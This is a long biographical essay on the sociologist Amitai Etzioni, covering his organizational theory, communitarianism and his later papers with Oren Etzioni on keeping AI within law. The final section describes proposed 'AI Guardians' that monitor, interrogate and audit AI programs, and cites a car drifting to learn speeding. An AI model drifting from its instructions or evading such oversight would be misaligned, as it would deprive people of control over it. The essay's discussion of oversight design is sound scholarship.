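# Amitai Etzioni: from communitarian sociology to the ethics of artificial intelligence

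## From refugee and soldier to sociologist at Columbia, 1929–1978

Amitai Etzioni (1929–2023) was an Israeli-American sociologist who became known for a study of how organizations control their members. He later advised the Carter White House and founded the communitarian movement, which holds that a good society balances individual rights with responsibilities to the community and its shared values. In 2016, aged 87, he began publishing on artificial intelligence with his son Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist who then headed the Allen Institute for AI. They examined how a society can keep machines that make their own decisions within its laws and values. Etzioni was not an engineer, but he had spent some sixty years on the related questions of what makes people follow rules and who should decide what the rules are.

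### Palestine, the Palmach and Martin Buber

Etzioni was born Werner Falk in Cologne on 4 January 1929 and left Nazi Germany as a small boy. In an interview printed in Reese-Schaefer's *Amitai Etzioni*, an introduction to his thought, he recalled that his family waited in Athens for a year because the British had mixed up its entry permit with another family's. By that account, they reached Palestine, then under British rule, in 1936; GW Today's *In Memoriam* (2023), his university's obituary, gives the year as 1937.

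Accounts of his name differ more. In some, the whole family took the name Etzioni after arriving. He told Reese-Schaefer that his parents never changed their names, and that Hebrew names were customary among settlers who wanted to break with the European past. Amitai, from the Hebrew for truth, dates from his schooldays. Etzioni seems to have begun as a teenage pen name, which he adopted for good when his underground unit had to issue its members false papers. His memoir *My Brother's Keeper* (2003), on which the Jewish news agency JTA draws, traces the surname to a folk tale about a boy who learns from a tree (*etz* in Hebrew) to protect nature.

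His parents helped found Kfar Shmaryahu, a farming village where each family had its own land but all shopped and sold their produce together. As a boy, he went with his father to meetings where the members argued about how cooperative they needed to be, a question they never settled. In his memoir he calls this "a high school of communitarian theory and practice". He later spent a year on a kibbutz, where members held everything in common, and found it "excessively communal", with little room for privacy.

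In between, Etzioni attended Ben Shemen, a boarding school with its own farm. In an excerpt from the memoir, published by Education Next as *A Kibbutz Education*, he describes how four adults shared responsibility for each child: a teacher, a house mother, a youth leader and a farm foreman. They met regularly to compare notes. If a boy defied the foreman, the house mother heard of it and used his affection for her to persuade him to cooperate. Etzioni wrote about the arrangement with gratitude. It was also a form of social control of the kind he would classify in his first academic book.

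In the spring of 1946, at seventeen, Etzioni left school without finishing and joined the Palmach, the strike force of the Haganah, an underground army that Jews in Palestine had formed under British rule. The Palmach blew up bridges and police stations and smuggled in Jewish refugees whom the British were keeping out. Unlike the rival Irgun, it aimed more to sway public opinion in Britain and abroad than to cause casualties. When the 1948 war began and the Arab Legion besieged Jerusalem, Etzioni's unit slipped through the lines to help defend the city. It also fought at Latrun and along the "Burma Road" to open a corridor to Tel Aviv.

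The GW Hatchet, a university newspaper, reports that Etzioni served as a "brigade commander", citing the *New York Times*. But he told Reese-Schaefer that he had been "a very low ranking commander", which is far more plausible for a nineteen-year-old soldier.

Etzioni published a war diary in Hebrew in 1952 but refused every offer to publish it in English, because he considered it the ruminations of a very young man. He never doubted that the Jewish side had been right to defend itself. But he had watched friends die, and he came to think that both sides could have avoided much of the killing by accepting partition. He said the war left him with an abhorrence of violence.

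The army released Etzioni on 1 January 1950, and the Hebrew University would not consider him without a high school diploma. After three weeks of looking for work, he saw a notice for a new school where the philosopher Martin Buber was training teachers of adults. He spent a year there as one of about forty students. Buber's best-known idea is the contrast between treating another person as a Thou, a partner in dialogue, and as an It, a thing to use. Etzioni kept Buber's emphasis on dialogue and on treating people as ends. But according to Reese-Schaefer, he came to think that Buber had no notion of individual rights and never asked how a person might avoid absorption into the group.

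The university then admitted him, and he earned a BA in sociology in 1954 and an MA in 1956. In 1957 he went to Berkeley, planning to stay a year. There he worked as a research assistant to the political sociologist Seymour Martin Lipset and finished his PhD in 1958, after eighteen months. He then took a job at Columbia, which was also supposed to last one year.

### Why people comply

Early in his time at Columbia, Etzioni used a review of the film *Hiroshima mon amour* to argue against nuclear war. Paul Lazarsfeld and Robert Merton, the department's two leading figures, took him aside. He recalled them saying that they liked him, but that he would have no future as a sociologist if he carried on with this "social work". He decided to lead "two parallel lives", one academic and one public, and wrote a book of theory that earned him tenure two years out of graduate school.

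In that book, *A Comparative Analysis of Complex Organizations* (1961), Etzioni asked why the members of an organization do what it requires of them. His answer combined the kind of power used by those in charge with the members' attitude towards the organization, which he called involvement. He distinguished three kinds of each.

| Power | What it works with | Involvement it meets | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
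| Coercive | Force, confinement, threats | Alienative: strong hostility | Prison |
| Remunerative | Wages and other material rewards | Calculative: a mild attachment that depends on the return | Factory |
| Normative | Esteem, ritual, appeals to shared belief | Moral: strong commitment | Church |

Three kinds of power and three of involvement make nine possible pairings, but Etzioni expected the ones in the table to be the most common, because each kind of power tends to produce the attitude that suits it and weaken the others. Prisoners who hate the prison do not care what the warden thinks of them, so the warden relies on locks and guards, and the prisoners go on hating it. If a factory owner brought in armed guards to speed up the line, workers who had come for the wage would become hostile, and the wage would no longer be enough to keep them. If a church paid its members to attend, they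 would soon be coming for the money.

So a mismatched organization works badly and tends to drift towards one of the stable pairs. Real organizations often mix the types. A school relies mostly on normative power. On this theory, a principal who tries to run it with threats and bonuses will get less out of teachers and pupils.

The scheme succeeded partly because it is simple and other researchers could test it. According to Coughlin's profile *Amitai Etzioni* (1994), written for the American Sociological Association, the revised edition cites several hundred studies based on the theory. Some researchers tested parts of it, while others extended or disputed it. Coughlin adds that before Etzioni's books hardly anyone spoke of "organizational sociology"; the field was called industrial sociology.

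### Against the bomb and the war

Etzioni also campaigned outside his academic work. He saw two camps in the early 1960s argument over nuclear weapons: people who thought bigger arsenals made war less likely, and a few pacifists who wanted the United States to disarm alone. *The Hard Way to Peace* (1962) and *Winning Without War* (1964) set out a middle course.

Etzioni proposed that one side begin with small gestures that would not weaken its security, such as freeing a captured spy, without negotiating them first. It would then wait for a response and, if one came, make another gesture. The two sides would negotiate cuts in weapons, with verification at each step, only after several rounds had lowered the tension. Etzioni later said the gestures were meant to convince Americans that talks were possible, though they appeared to be aimed at the Russians.

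He thought events had tested the idea twice. In 1963 President Kennedy gave a conciliatory speech, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev responded within a day, and six or seven uncoordinated steps followed. Etzioni studied the American press over those months and found that it moved from suspecting a trick to writing about détente. By his account, the thaw ended with Kennedy's assassination.

The other case was the arms reduction treaty that grew out of the 1986 summit between Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev. Etzioni said it "did exactly what I recommended", which claims too much. He granted in the same interview that Reagan's people had certainly not read him, and that there was "something to" the view that the arms race had helped to bankrupt the Soviet Union. An arms race is close to the opposite of what he had advised. Reese-Schaefer admires the plan but considers enforcement its weakest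 point, because Etzioni wanted to leave it to United Nations observers.

His first article against the Vietnam War appeared in the *Washington Post* in 1964. When he read his FBI file years later, he learned that the bureau had kept people from putting up posters for his talk in Frankfurt. The student movement liked him until part of it turned to violence. During the riots at Columbia, he was one of a few teachers who stood between the left-wing and right-wing students to keep them from fighting.

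### A society that steers itself

*The Active Society* (1968), a product of those years, examines whether a whole society can change itself on purpose. Etzioni dedicated it to "the Active Ones", in particular his students at Columbia and Berkeley, and always thought it his best book.

He borrowed the framework from cybernetics, the study of how machines and organisms regulate themselves. A machine under automatic control takes in information, compares its state with a goal and corrects itself. Etzioni argued that a society needs four things to do the same:

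- **Knowledge.** The society has to find out what is happening to it and criticize its own picture of itself. Etzioni put great weight on this, because a group can share knowledge without losing it, as it cannot share land or money.
- **Decision-making.** Nobody can examine every option, and a government that takes only small steps from where it stands will miss the large choices. Etzioni proposed "mixed scanning": a rough look across the whole field, then a close look at the few places that seem to matter.
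- **Power.** Decisions need levers, and the three kinds from the earlier book return here. Force can hold a conquered country for a while, but lasting control needs material benefits and, before long, shared norms.
- **Consensus.** The groups that make up the society have to support the direction it takes.

Etzioni based his case for democracy on consensus, where the comparison with a machine fails. A factory machine obeys the signal an engineer designs, but people respond reliably only to signals they have helped to create. His favourite illustration, from the interview some thirty years later, compared Prohibition with the laws against smoking in public. A religious minority pushed Prohibition through from above; it led to corruption, and the country repealed it. The smoking laws followed twenty-five years of public argument, and people mostly obeyed them without police. Two hand-picked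 cases do not prove much, and the smoking laws also had the support of medical evidence. Still, the cases show what he meant by steering and why he objected when people took the word to mean control by experts.

Etzioni also argued from human nature that people everywhere have the same six basic needs: affection, recognition, a context that gives life meaning, rewards at tolerable intervals, some stability in how society hands out rewards, and a variety of roles to suit different talents. He held that rulers cannot train these needs away, and cited as evidence that even the second generation in very austere societies never fully adapts to the system. He concluded that a government that does not listen will run into apathy, crime or revolt, however good its information is.

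Etzioni thought a society was worse if it put its effort into looking responsive when it was not, and he called such a society inauthentic. He compared elections between two parties of the same elite to "a town with two newspapers run by one man".

Etzioni wrote that people can be alienated without knowing it; the concept belongs to "the critical intellectual and the social scientist". But if experts can know better than citizens what the citizens need, the argument for letting citizens steer society is weaker than it looks. Etzioni replied that researchers can measure alienation, chiefly by comparing societies. Although measurement helps to establish that something is wrong, someone still has to choose the remedy, so the book does not resolve the difficulty.

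Some of his readers adopted only what the book said about the role of experts. Early in Helmut Schmidt's chancellorship, officials in the West German chancellery tried to put a theory of steering based on Etzioni's work into practice from the top down. Reese-Schaefer calls this "an absolute misunderstanding" and reports that it failed.

### Judging technology before AI

Etzioni passed judgment on other technologies before AI. He wrote *The Moon-Doggle*, a polemic against the Apollo programme, and argued about the space race with the rocket engineer Wernher von Braun. The *New York Times* obituary in History News Network's *Amitai Etzioni, Theorist of Communitarianism, Dies at 94* mentions their argument. He went further in his work on genetics.

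In 1968 he published an article on what would happen once parents could choose the sex of their children. "Sex selection will cause a severe imbalance of the sexes," he predicted, with millions of men soon condemned to celibacy, prostitution or worse. *Sexing Babies* (2004), published in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, called the forecast wrong for the West. Its best evidence was that 77 percent of more than 3,000 requests at a Virginia sperm-sorting clinic were for girls. But the clinic served only couples who wanted to balance a family, so the figure is a poor guide to the preferences of parents in general.

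National birth figures are a better test. *Ethical Aspects of Sex Control* (2003), a staff paper for the President's Council on Bioethics, a US advisory body, takes 105 boys per 100 girls as the normal ratio. It reports a steady 104.8 in the United States, but 117 in China and in Delhi, and up to 120 in Armenia, Azerbaijan and Georgia. Etzioni was wrong about the United States, though he was right that the technology could badly skew a population where parents strongly preferred sons.

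He returned to the subject in *Genetic Fix* (1973), which grew out of a conference in Paris the year before. Its main proposal was to create local, national and international commissions to review experiments on human beings and genetic counseling. He wanted counseling to be available to all prospective parents but compulsory for none, and he wanted patients to know the risks before they consented. He suggested that couples visit both an institution and a family that loved a child with Down's syndrome before deciding whether to abort a fetus with the condition.

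In a hostile review of *Genetic Fix*, the Jesuit Lebel (1974) granted that Etzioni asked good questions and was right about consent. He denied that the proposed commissions were new, since Senator Walter Mondale was already trying to create one by law, and Etzioni had printed Mondale's bill in an appendix. Whatever its originality, the proposal shows that when a technology worried Etzioni, he wanted a second body to check the people doing the work, much as he later proposed in his AI papers that second programs check the first.

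He was doubtful about outright bans. He told Reese-Schaefer that if one country forbade a procedure, people would get it in another, so governments should give up control where they did not need it and let the public work out new norms. He even said that he had found it very hard to think of reasons to prohibit choosing a child's sex, since it was unlikely to cause social disturbances. He had reprinted the alarming 1968 article in the same book.

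According to most accounts, Etzioni left Columbia in 1978, after a period as chairman of the sociology department. He spent the following year in Washington as a guest scholar at the Brookings Institution, a policy research institute. Coughlin, however, writes that he remained on Columbia's faculty until 1980.

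## The White House and the communitarian movement, 1978–2015

Etzioni moved from Brookings to the Carter White House in 1979 and was a senior adviser on domestic affairs there until 1980. The German sociologist Wolfgang Streeck, once Etzioni's research assistant at Columbia, dates the move to 1978 in *In Memory of Amitai Etzioni* (2023), but Etzioni's university and Coughlin both give 1979. Streeck suspects that Etzioni also had Walter Mondale in mind when he took the job. Mondale was by then vice president and hoped to run for president after a second Carter term.

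His main theme in those years was "reindustrialization", a word he coined. Kirkus Reviews later called him "Carter's reindustrialization guru". In *The father of reindustrialization speaks*, published by The Christian Science Monitor in October 1980, he argued that Americans had consumed too much and invested too little for decades. He listed seven things that had made the first industrialization possible, including railroads, cheap energy, research and a motivated workforce. He thought only communications was in excellent shape, and he expected the repairs to take at least ten years. According to Reason's *What Kind of "Reindustrialization"?*, he backed a government-industry commission with a $5 billion loan fund, though he mocked the rescue of failing firms as "lemon socialism".

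He also argued that interest groups would have to ask for less, so that there was something left to invest, and that business would have to share the new wealth and stop trying to undo a century of social reform. He soon made much the same bargain central to his philosophy.

After Carter's defeat, Etzioni stayed in Washington. George Washington University appointed him its first University Professor in 1980, and he taught there for more than thirty years.

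### Self-interest and duty

From 1987 to 1989 Etzioni held a visiting chair at Harvard Business School, where he taught ethics and read up on economics. In *The Moral Dimension* (1988), he attacked the assumption behind most economic models that people have one overall aim, utility, and choose whichever option yields the most of it. Etzioni argued that people have at least two aims, and that neither can be reduced to the other. They want things for themselves, and they also feel bound by moral commitments learned largely from their communities. Because the two often conflict, he called people "moral wrestlers". He named his alternative the "I&We" paradigm.

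If a plumber reports a cash payment that could have been hidden from the tax office, an economist can preserve the model by counting honesty as one more thing the plumber enjoys. But a model that can fit any motive after the fact does not predict much. It also leaves out the struggle familiar to anyone who has been tempted.

The book's second argument was that competition works only when social bonds and government rules surround it, a condition Etzioni called "encapsulated competition". If everyone cheated whenever they could gain by it, even small sales would need a lawyer. In the last sentence of the book, he concluded that the more people live by neoclassical economics, the less able they are to sustain a market economy.

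In *The road not taken*, Beckert (2008) looked back at Etzioni's *The Moral Dimension* twenty years after its publication. He thinks Etzioni was right that people weigh their community's norms when they make economic decisions, and he notes that the book cited early experiments on fairness before anyone spoke of behavioral economics. But he suspects that Etzioni's "I&We" paradigm puts too much weight on norms to explain how modern markets hold together. He also suggests that economic sociologists neglected the book partly because it mixed an account of how people act with an argument about how they should.

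In 1989 Etzioni founded the Society for the Advancement of Socio-Economics, hoping it would create a discipline that could displace neoclassical economics. By 1994 the society had about 1,800 members in more than 40 countries, according to Coughlin, but neoclassical economics was not displaced.

### From the classroom to a platform

While preparing his Harvard classes, Etzioni read a report that young Americans felt strongly about their right to trial by a jury of their peers but did not want to serve on one. As he recalled in his 2013 essay *My Kingdom for a Wave*, in The American Scholar, he told his students that it was "morally obscene to take and not to give". He saw the same attitude in older people who wanted lower taxes and more services and, in 1991, in Americans who were proud of winning the Gulf War but did not want their children in the army.

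That is weak evidence that a whole society had become too individualistic, but others were reaching the same conclusion. Etzioni had been discussing it with the political theorist William Galston and other academics, and a group of them met in 1990 to work out which views they shared. In 1991 they founded a quarterly, *The Responsive Community*, with Etzioni as editor. His colleagues strongly objected to the name "communitarian", but he used it anyway.

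They issued the Responsive Communitarian Platform in the same year. In *Communitarianism revisited* (2014), Etzioni places the platform after his 1993 book, but this must be a slip, since he was already discussing the platform with a newspaper in 1992. Galston and the legal scholar Mary Ann Glendon helped draft it, and close to 100 scholars and public intellectuals endorsed it at the start. They called for national service, more parental leave, tougher divorce laws and wider jury participation.

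The drafters argued over the phrase "universal values". The sociologists Robert Bellah and Philip Selznick disliked anything that suggested absolute values. Etzioni insisted on them, because without them no one could criticize a community that agreed to stone adulterous women.

Etzioni published *The Spirit of Community*, a book for general readers, in 1993 and founded the Communitarian Network the same year to spread communitarian ideas. The American Sociological Association elected him president for 1994–95, and his presidential address was on the communitarian perspective.

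The movement's influence on governments is harder to judge. The best-documented link in Washington is Galston, who joined the Clinton White House and helped launch AmeriCorps, a community service program. Clinton had opened his 1992 campaign with a call for "opportunity, responsibility, and community". *The Everything Expert*, a hostile review of Etzioni's memoir in The Nation, reports that Clinton left a copy of *The Spirit of Community* on his desk when the press visited, and told Etzioni, "You are my inspiration".

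Since 1918, a clause in the British Labour Party's constitution had committed it to bringing industry into common ownership. In 1995, while Etzioni was visiting London, Tony Blair persuaded the party to replace that clause with one that included the words "the rights we enjoy reflect the duties we owe". The *Sunday Times* found the new wording "remarkably Etzioni-ite". British newspapers called Etzioni the father of Blair's ideas, a title he said he had never claimed.

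The resemblance is real, but Blair had his own reasons to drop a promise that the Conservatives used to frighten voters. Streeck is less charitable to both leaders, arguing that they met Etzioni to show they were serious about morality while their parties were losing touch with their traditional voters. Both readings can be true, and Etzioni gave centrist politicians a good vocabulary for what they already wanted to do.

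### When a society may limit a right

Liberal communitarianism, Etzioni's own version, starts from the claim that individual rights and the common good have equal standing. Below a certain level of public order, the two increase together. When a city with very high crime becomes safer, for example, its residents gain both security and freedom. Above that level, rights and the common good begin to compete and have to be balanced.

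Etzioni thought the right balance depended on a society's history and on what it had lately neglected. He compared a society to a marble rolling in a bowl, which swings past the centre each time and might one day fly over the rim. He also pointed out that American law already strikes a balance, since the Fourth Amendment forbids only "unreasonable" searches.

"Balance" alone would justify almost anything, and Etzioni knew he needed something firmer. In *The Limits of Privacy* (1999) he set tests for anyone who wants to limit a right, and he restated them in later books. They come to roughly this:

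1. The society faces a serious and documented problem, as opposed to a hypothetical one.
2. Limiting the right would bring a significant gain to the common good that milder measures would not.
3. The limit intrudes as little as possible.
4. The society treats the harmful side effects, above all through accountability and oversight.

One of the book's cases is compulsory HIV testing of newborns. Etzioni favoured it because he considered the child's health more important than the mother's privacy. The test affects her privacy because a newborn carries its mother's antibodies. A positive result therefore shows that she has the virus, even if she never agreed to a test, though the baby may be uninfected.

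The case easily passes the first test, since HIV was killing children in the 1990s. On the second, a doctor who knows the result can start treatment early and warn the mother that breastfeeding may infect a child who does not yet have the virus. It is harder to say whether voluntary testing would do nearly as well. If good counselling persuades almost every mother, compulsion adds little, and it may frighten some women away from hospitals. The tests at least direct the argument towards this question of fact.

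The third is easier to meet, because hospitals already take a drop of blood from newborns to screen for other diseases, and only the mother and her doctors need to learn the result. The fourth requires protection against insurers, employers or violent partners who might find out, and care for the mother as well as the child.

The tests do not specify, however, how serious a problem must be or how large a gain counts as significant, so two people can agree on every fact about HIV and still disagree about the policy. This gap also matters for the book's other proposals. According to The New York Times' *Amitai Etzioni, 94, Dies; Envisioned a Society Built on the Common Good* (2023), Etzioni also wanted governments to be able to break encryption to catch terrorists and pedophiles, and a universal identity system to find tax evaders, illegal immigrants and fathers who did not pay child support.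 An identity system burdens everyone to catch a few people. It also outlasts the government that builds it, and a later government may care less about oversight.

### Moral dialogue

Etzioni did not want to leave decisions about the common good to officials. He favored moral dialogue, the long, disorderly conversation through which a society changes its mind about right and wrong. People hold it at dinner tables, in places of worship and around the office coffee pot. He distinguished it from the dispassionate exchange of evidence that political philosophers tend to admire. Evidence can address whether the death penalty deters murder, for example, but the question of whether a state should ever deliberately kill someone calls for moral dialogue.

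Etzioni contrasted this with the work of the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, whose rules for a fair discussion were to include everyone affected, give all an equal chance to speak, and allow no coercion. Etzioni thought fair rules were not enough, because people also need to agree on some matters of substance.

Once people agree on a new norm, neighbours and colleagues enforce it through approval and disapproval, with little need for police. Etzioni claimed that most moral dialogues end in agreement, and cited changed attitudes to women, minorities and the environment. But he picked these successes in hindsight. He mentioned abortion only as the counterexample people usually give, though Americans have argued about it for half a century without settling it.

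Etzioni granted that agreement does not make something right, since a community can agree unanimously to lynch strangers. If one hospital ethics committee votes 5 to 0 and another 3 to 2, he wrote, the first ruling is easier to follow but no more moral. He therefore held that a few moral truths are self-evident and that people can use them to judge what any community decides.

The sociologist Hans Joas objected that nobody would need to proclaim a truth that was really self-evident. Etzioni replied that people miss such truths when they live in closed societies or are dulled by drugs or television. This reply is weak because it lets him explain away anyone who disagrees.

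### Rights, community and society: three lines of criticism

Civil libertarians made the most damaging criticism. Nadine Strossen, then president of the American Civil Liberties Union, told the *New York Times* that communitarians talked about voluntary measures, but their language became "very slippery" once government was involved. She had in mind obstacles to divorce, moral teaching in public schools and wider police powers to search. Etzioni answered in a profile in *Utne* magazine that communitarians "don't appeal to law, but to people's judgment". That does not fit his own program, which included tougher divorce laws, compulsory HIV tests and mandatory national service, all of which rely on law.

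Etzioni had a better answer in his theory of social control. A steel barrier in front of a hospital fire lane stops drivers, while a stern sign leaves the choice to them, and he wanted a society that relied mostly on persuasion, as with the sign. He also called his movement "responsive" or "liberal" communitarianism to distinguish it from the views of leaders such as Singapore's Lee Kuan Yew, who praised duty and gave far less weight to rights. But Etzioni also believed that people absorb their community's values so thoroughly that they mistake its prescriptions for their own free choices. If so, social pressure can affect a person more deeply than a barrier can, and the absence of police would have done little to relieve a gay teenager in a disapproving small town.

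In *The Problems of Communitarian Politics* (1999), the political theorist Elizabeth Frazer argued that the word "community" was too vague to build a politics on. She also rejected the idea that a community has the same moral standing as a person. Etzioni had already tried to answer similar complaints by defining a community as "a web of affect-laden relationships among a group of individuals", together with a commitment to shared values and a shared history.

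The definition of community fits the village where Etzioni grew up but fits a nation of 300 million strangers much less well, yet he wanted to apply the word to nations and even to groups of nations. The definition also does not establish who speaks for a community when its members disagree, which a government would need to know before limiting anyone's rights on the community's behalf.

Simon Prideaux, in *From Organisational Theory to the New Communitarianism of Amitai Etzioni* (2002), traced the problems in Etzioni's communitarianism to his early work on organizations. Functionalism, the dominant school of American sociology in the 1950s, treated a society as a system whose parts work together to keep it stable. Prideaux argued that Etzioni had extended this approach from organizations to society as a whole, and so looked for failing parts, such as weak families and schools, and overlooked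 conflicts built into the economy. In Prideaux's view, Etzioni also took the United States since the 1950s as his model and neglected how much communities differ.

Etzioni's writings partly answer Prideaux's charge. He insisted that no single balance suits every society, and in *The Moral Dimension* he described a conflict within capitalism, which wears away the morals it depends on. The charge fits the platform better. Its signatories said a good deal about divorce and duty. According to a review of Etzioni's last book in *The American Scholar*, his fellow communitarians later supported Clinton's welfare cuts.

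### Losing the audience

Etzioni reports in his memoir that the phrase "rights and responsibilities" appeared 6,183 times in the fifty leading American newspapers during the 1990s. By the late 1990s, however, he had begun to receive fewer invitations. In *My Kingdom for a Wave*, written as he was about to turn 85, he admitted that editors who had once published him now turned him down, and that "no one seems to be listening".

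He gave several reasons. Broadcasters wanted one liberal and one conservative, and he was neither. They also preferred specialists, while he wrote about everything. *Time* had called him "the everything expert", which he knew was not a compliment. He thought his biggest mistake was arguing against treating China as an enemy when influential people wanted an enemy. He also believed that ideas succeed only when they suit their time, and that his had suited the reaction against Reagan and Thatcher.

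The last explanation fits the dates best, since by Etzioni's own count press interest peaked in the mid-1990s, well before the quarrel over China. The Nation adds an explanation he left out, that people got tired of hearing him answer every question with a call to balance rights and responsibilities.

He still published in academic journals and wrote increasingly about technology. In *Privacy in a Cyber Age* (2015), he argued that American privacy law paid too much attention to how someone obtains information, for instance by entering a home or tapping a telephone. He proposed considering together how much information someone collects, how sensitive it is, and how far computers store it, combine it with other records and analyze it. He called the last of these "cybernation".

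A single pharmacy receipt reveals little, but a program that combines years of receipts with a person's searches and movements can infer an illness the person has told nobody about, even though no single record was secret. Under the fourth of Etzioni's tests, whoever runs such a program needs close supervision. But human inspectors cannot follow millions of automated inferences, and a year later Etzioni and his son Oren proposed giving part of the supervision to other programs.

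## Keeping machines within law and values: the papers with Oren Etzioni, 2016–2017

Oren Etzioni earned Harvard's first degree in computer science in 1986 and became a professor at the University of Washington. He also founded several companies, including Farecast, which predicted whether air fares would rise or fall. In 2014 he became the first head of AI2, a nonprofit research institute in Seattle funded by Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft. He told Pasovsky (2018), in *Why Stereo Systems Won’t Turn into the Death Star*, that Allen had first asked him whether a program could read a reference book and answer questions about it, which no program could do at the time. He ran the institute until September 2022, according to his AI2 staff biography, *Oren Etzioni*.

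Oren told University of Washington Magazine that he first took an interest in computers because his father was always giving him articles about AI. "He was worried that I would become a pure mathematician," Oren said.

Amitai and Oren described their collaboration in a joint interview with *Der Spiegel* in May 2023, two weeks before Amitai's death (Demling 2023, translated into Vietnamese as *Trí tuệ nhân tạo*). Oren said his father was extremely curious and asked him questions, and that their disagreements got them talking. Amitai said the family took a two-week holiday together every year. They called their essays on the design of AI systems the "Marbella Papers", after the Spanish resort where they worked on them.

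Neither Amitai nor Oren said who had the idea first or who wrote which part, but the references offer some clues. The passages on privacy and moral dialogue draw on Amitai's earlier work, and a suggestion that researchers define "harm" formally goes back to a paper Oren co-wrote in 1994.

Amitai and Oren Etzioni made their main argument in four papers. The earliest proposed "AI assisted ethics". They wrote *Keeping AI Legal* (2016) for lawyers, *Designing AI Systems that Obey Our Laws and Values* (2016) for computer scientists, and *Incorporating Ethics into Artificial Intelligence* (2017) for philosophers.

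### Machines that drift

The Etzionis started from three claims about smart machines, by which they meant devices guided by AI. The machines make many decisions on their own. They keep learning after release, so they can drift from their programmers' instructions. And people cannot follow how they reach their conclusions. For example, a driverless car programmed to obey the speed limit might learn to speed from other cars on the road, so testing it before it went on sale would not be enough.

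The Etzionis' evidence for drift was weak. For the speeding car, they cited a BBC report headlined "Google's Driverless Cars Designed to Exceed Speed Limit", but the speeding it describes was the designers' choice. Another of their examples, emergency brakes that stop a car for no good reason, could be an ordinary malfunction. Developers also commonly freeze a system after training it and release changes as a new version, which they can test.

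The claim about opacity has held up better, since nobody can tell why a large neural network made a decision by reading the billions of numbers inside it. But the Etzionis went too far when they wrote that a program keeps no record of its steps. A bank can save an application along with the version of the program that assessed it and run the decision again, though this doesn't give the bank an explanation that a person can understand.

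Oren did not think a law could force machines to explain their decisions. He told Pasovsky that judges' reasoning is hidden too, that people make up explanations for their actions afterwards, and that compulsory transparency would produce lip service.

### The case against teaching machines ethics

The Etzionis argued against programming a moral theory into a machine and letting it work out each case, as some researchers wanted to do, because every theory sometimes gives answers most people reject. Kant's ban on lying would oblige someone to tell a murderer where the victim was hiding. A car programmed only to minimize damage might crash into the cheaper of two cars. People take their first values from those who raise them and revise them as they meet other groups, rather than living by one theory.

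Others wanted machines to learn ethics by watching people. This had worked for driving, where an early Carnegie Mellon vehicle could follow a highway after two or three minutes of training from a human driver. But moral emergencies are rare. American roads saw 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so a car would have to observe a driver for several lifetimes to learn from such emergencies. If it learned from millions of drivers at once, it would pick up whatever was common, right or wrong, including speeding and tailgating.

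The Etzionis also cited an experiment by Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, who asked people whether a driverless car should sacrifice its passenger to save a larger number of pedestrians. Most approved of such cars for other people but wanted their own car to protect them.

The point about common behavior still holds, but the point about rarity is much weaker now, because language models learn from a great deal of written moral argument and from people who rate their answers. They can discuss a dilemma that nobody has put to them before, though that does not guarantee that they will act well.

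In 2017 Amitai and Oren argued that machines hardly needed to be taught ethics, and they doubted that anyone could teach them. By 2023 Amitai had changed his mind, and he told Demling that people needed to find a way to teach ethics to AI models. He wanted the models to learn the values that religious and social groups live by, with different models for groups that disagree.

### Tools, not moral agents

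In the 2017 paper, the Etzionis also denied that smart machines were moral agents, beings that can make moral choices and bear responsibility for them. They treated autonomy as a matter of degree. A hammer has none, a navigation device that picks the shortest route has a little, and one that reroutes around an accident has more. But even a robot that invents a new dish for dinner serves a goal someone gave it. They quoted the technologist Brad Templeton's remark that a robot will be truly autonomous when someone sends it to work and it goes to the beach.

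It follows that reprogramming a speeding car does not wrong it, because the car is a faulty tool, whereas rewiring the brain of a person who speeds would be an outrage.

The Etzionis wanted people to build "AI partners", which assist a human who remains the moral agent, rather than "AI minds", which replace the human. In *The ethics of robotic caregivers* (2018) they argued that many worries about machines that look after children or the elderly disappear if the machines work alongside human carers. They conceded that a machine acting entirely on its own would have to make moral decisions and would carry some of the responsibility. They counted Google's fully driverless car as an AI mind. Driverless taxis now carry passengers in several American cities, and they would also be AI minds under the Etzionis' classification.

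Lawmakers have so far assigned responsibility for self-driving cars without making the car a moral agent. *Keeping AI Legal* opens with a California policeman who stopped a Google car for driving too slowly, which raised the question of whether he could have cited the passenger, the owner, the programmer or the computer. Texas decided in 2017 to treat the owner of the automated driving system as the operator under its traffic laws. Under California's Assembly Bill 1777, which took effect in July 2026, police can issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer. Both states hold a company responsible, much as the Etzionis wanted.

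### What the law decides and what it leaves open

The Etzionis divided a machine's ethical decisions according to who should make them. Society has already made some through its legislatures and courts, such as that cars must stop at stop signs and drivers must not leave the scene of a crash, so neither a car nor its owner needs to deliberate about these. They thought the machine should follow its owner on decisions that society leaves to individuals, such as whether to pick up a hitchhiker or pay more for cleaner fuel.

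In a *New York Times* essay, reprinted in The Community Voice as *How to regulate artificial intelligence* (2017), Oren Etzioni proposed the rule that an AI system must obey all the laws that apply to its human operator, whether the system belongs to a person, a company or a government.

This makes the problem much smaller, because a programmer does not need a theory of ethics to make a car stop at a red light. It also gave the Etzionis an answer to people who feared that a car would copy its owner's habit of speeding past schools. The law forbids speeding, so the owner's preferences do not count. They argued that when the law leaves a choice open, society has judged that the choice is not significantly harmful.

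But their own example of a mixed case shows a gap. The law requires cars to yield to pedestrians, and the Etzionis would let the owner's values determine how wide a margin to leave beyond the legal minimum. An inconsiderate owner would then save a few seconds while the pedestrian bore the extra risk, so this is hardly a private choice like donating to charity.

### AI Guardians

In *Designing AI Systems that Obey Our Laws and Values*, the Etzionis pointed out that workers have supervisors and businesses have accountants, but AI had no similar oversight. Because human inspectors could not keep up with programs that learn, the Etzionis proposed dividing AI into operational programs, which do the first-line work, and several types of AI Guardians, which oversee them.

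| Guardian | What it does | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Monitor | Watches a program as it runs | Rides along in a driverless car to stop it from learning to speed |
| Interrogator | Finds out why a program acted as it did | Checks whether a bank's program called in a cancer patient's loan because of illegally obtained medical records or guessed the illness from purchases such as a wig |
| Auditor | Looks for bias and conflicts of interest | Checks whether financial software favors investments in which its developers have a stake |
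| Inspector | Reviews security programs | Follows up unauthorized access to information |
| Enforcer | Acts when a warning fails | Alerts the clients of a military contractor that ignores repeated hacking |

Their most detailed example, in *Keeping AI Legal*, is an imaginary lawsuit by Black loan applicants against a bank that has used an AI program for three years to decide on loans. The applicants show that the program rejected them while approving white applicants whose credit scores were no better. The bank replies that it had ordered software that used neither race nor a stand-in for race, such as a zip code.

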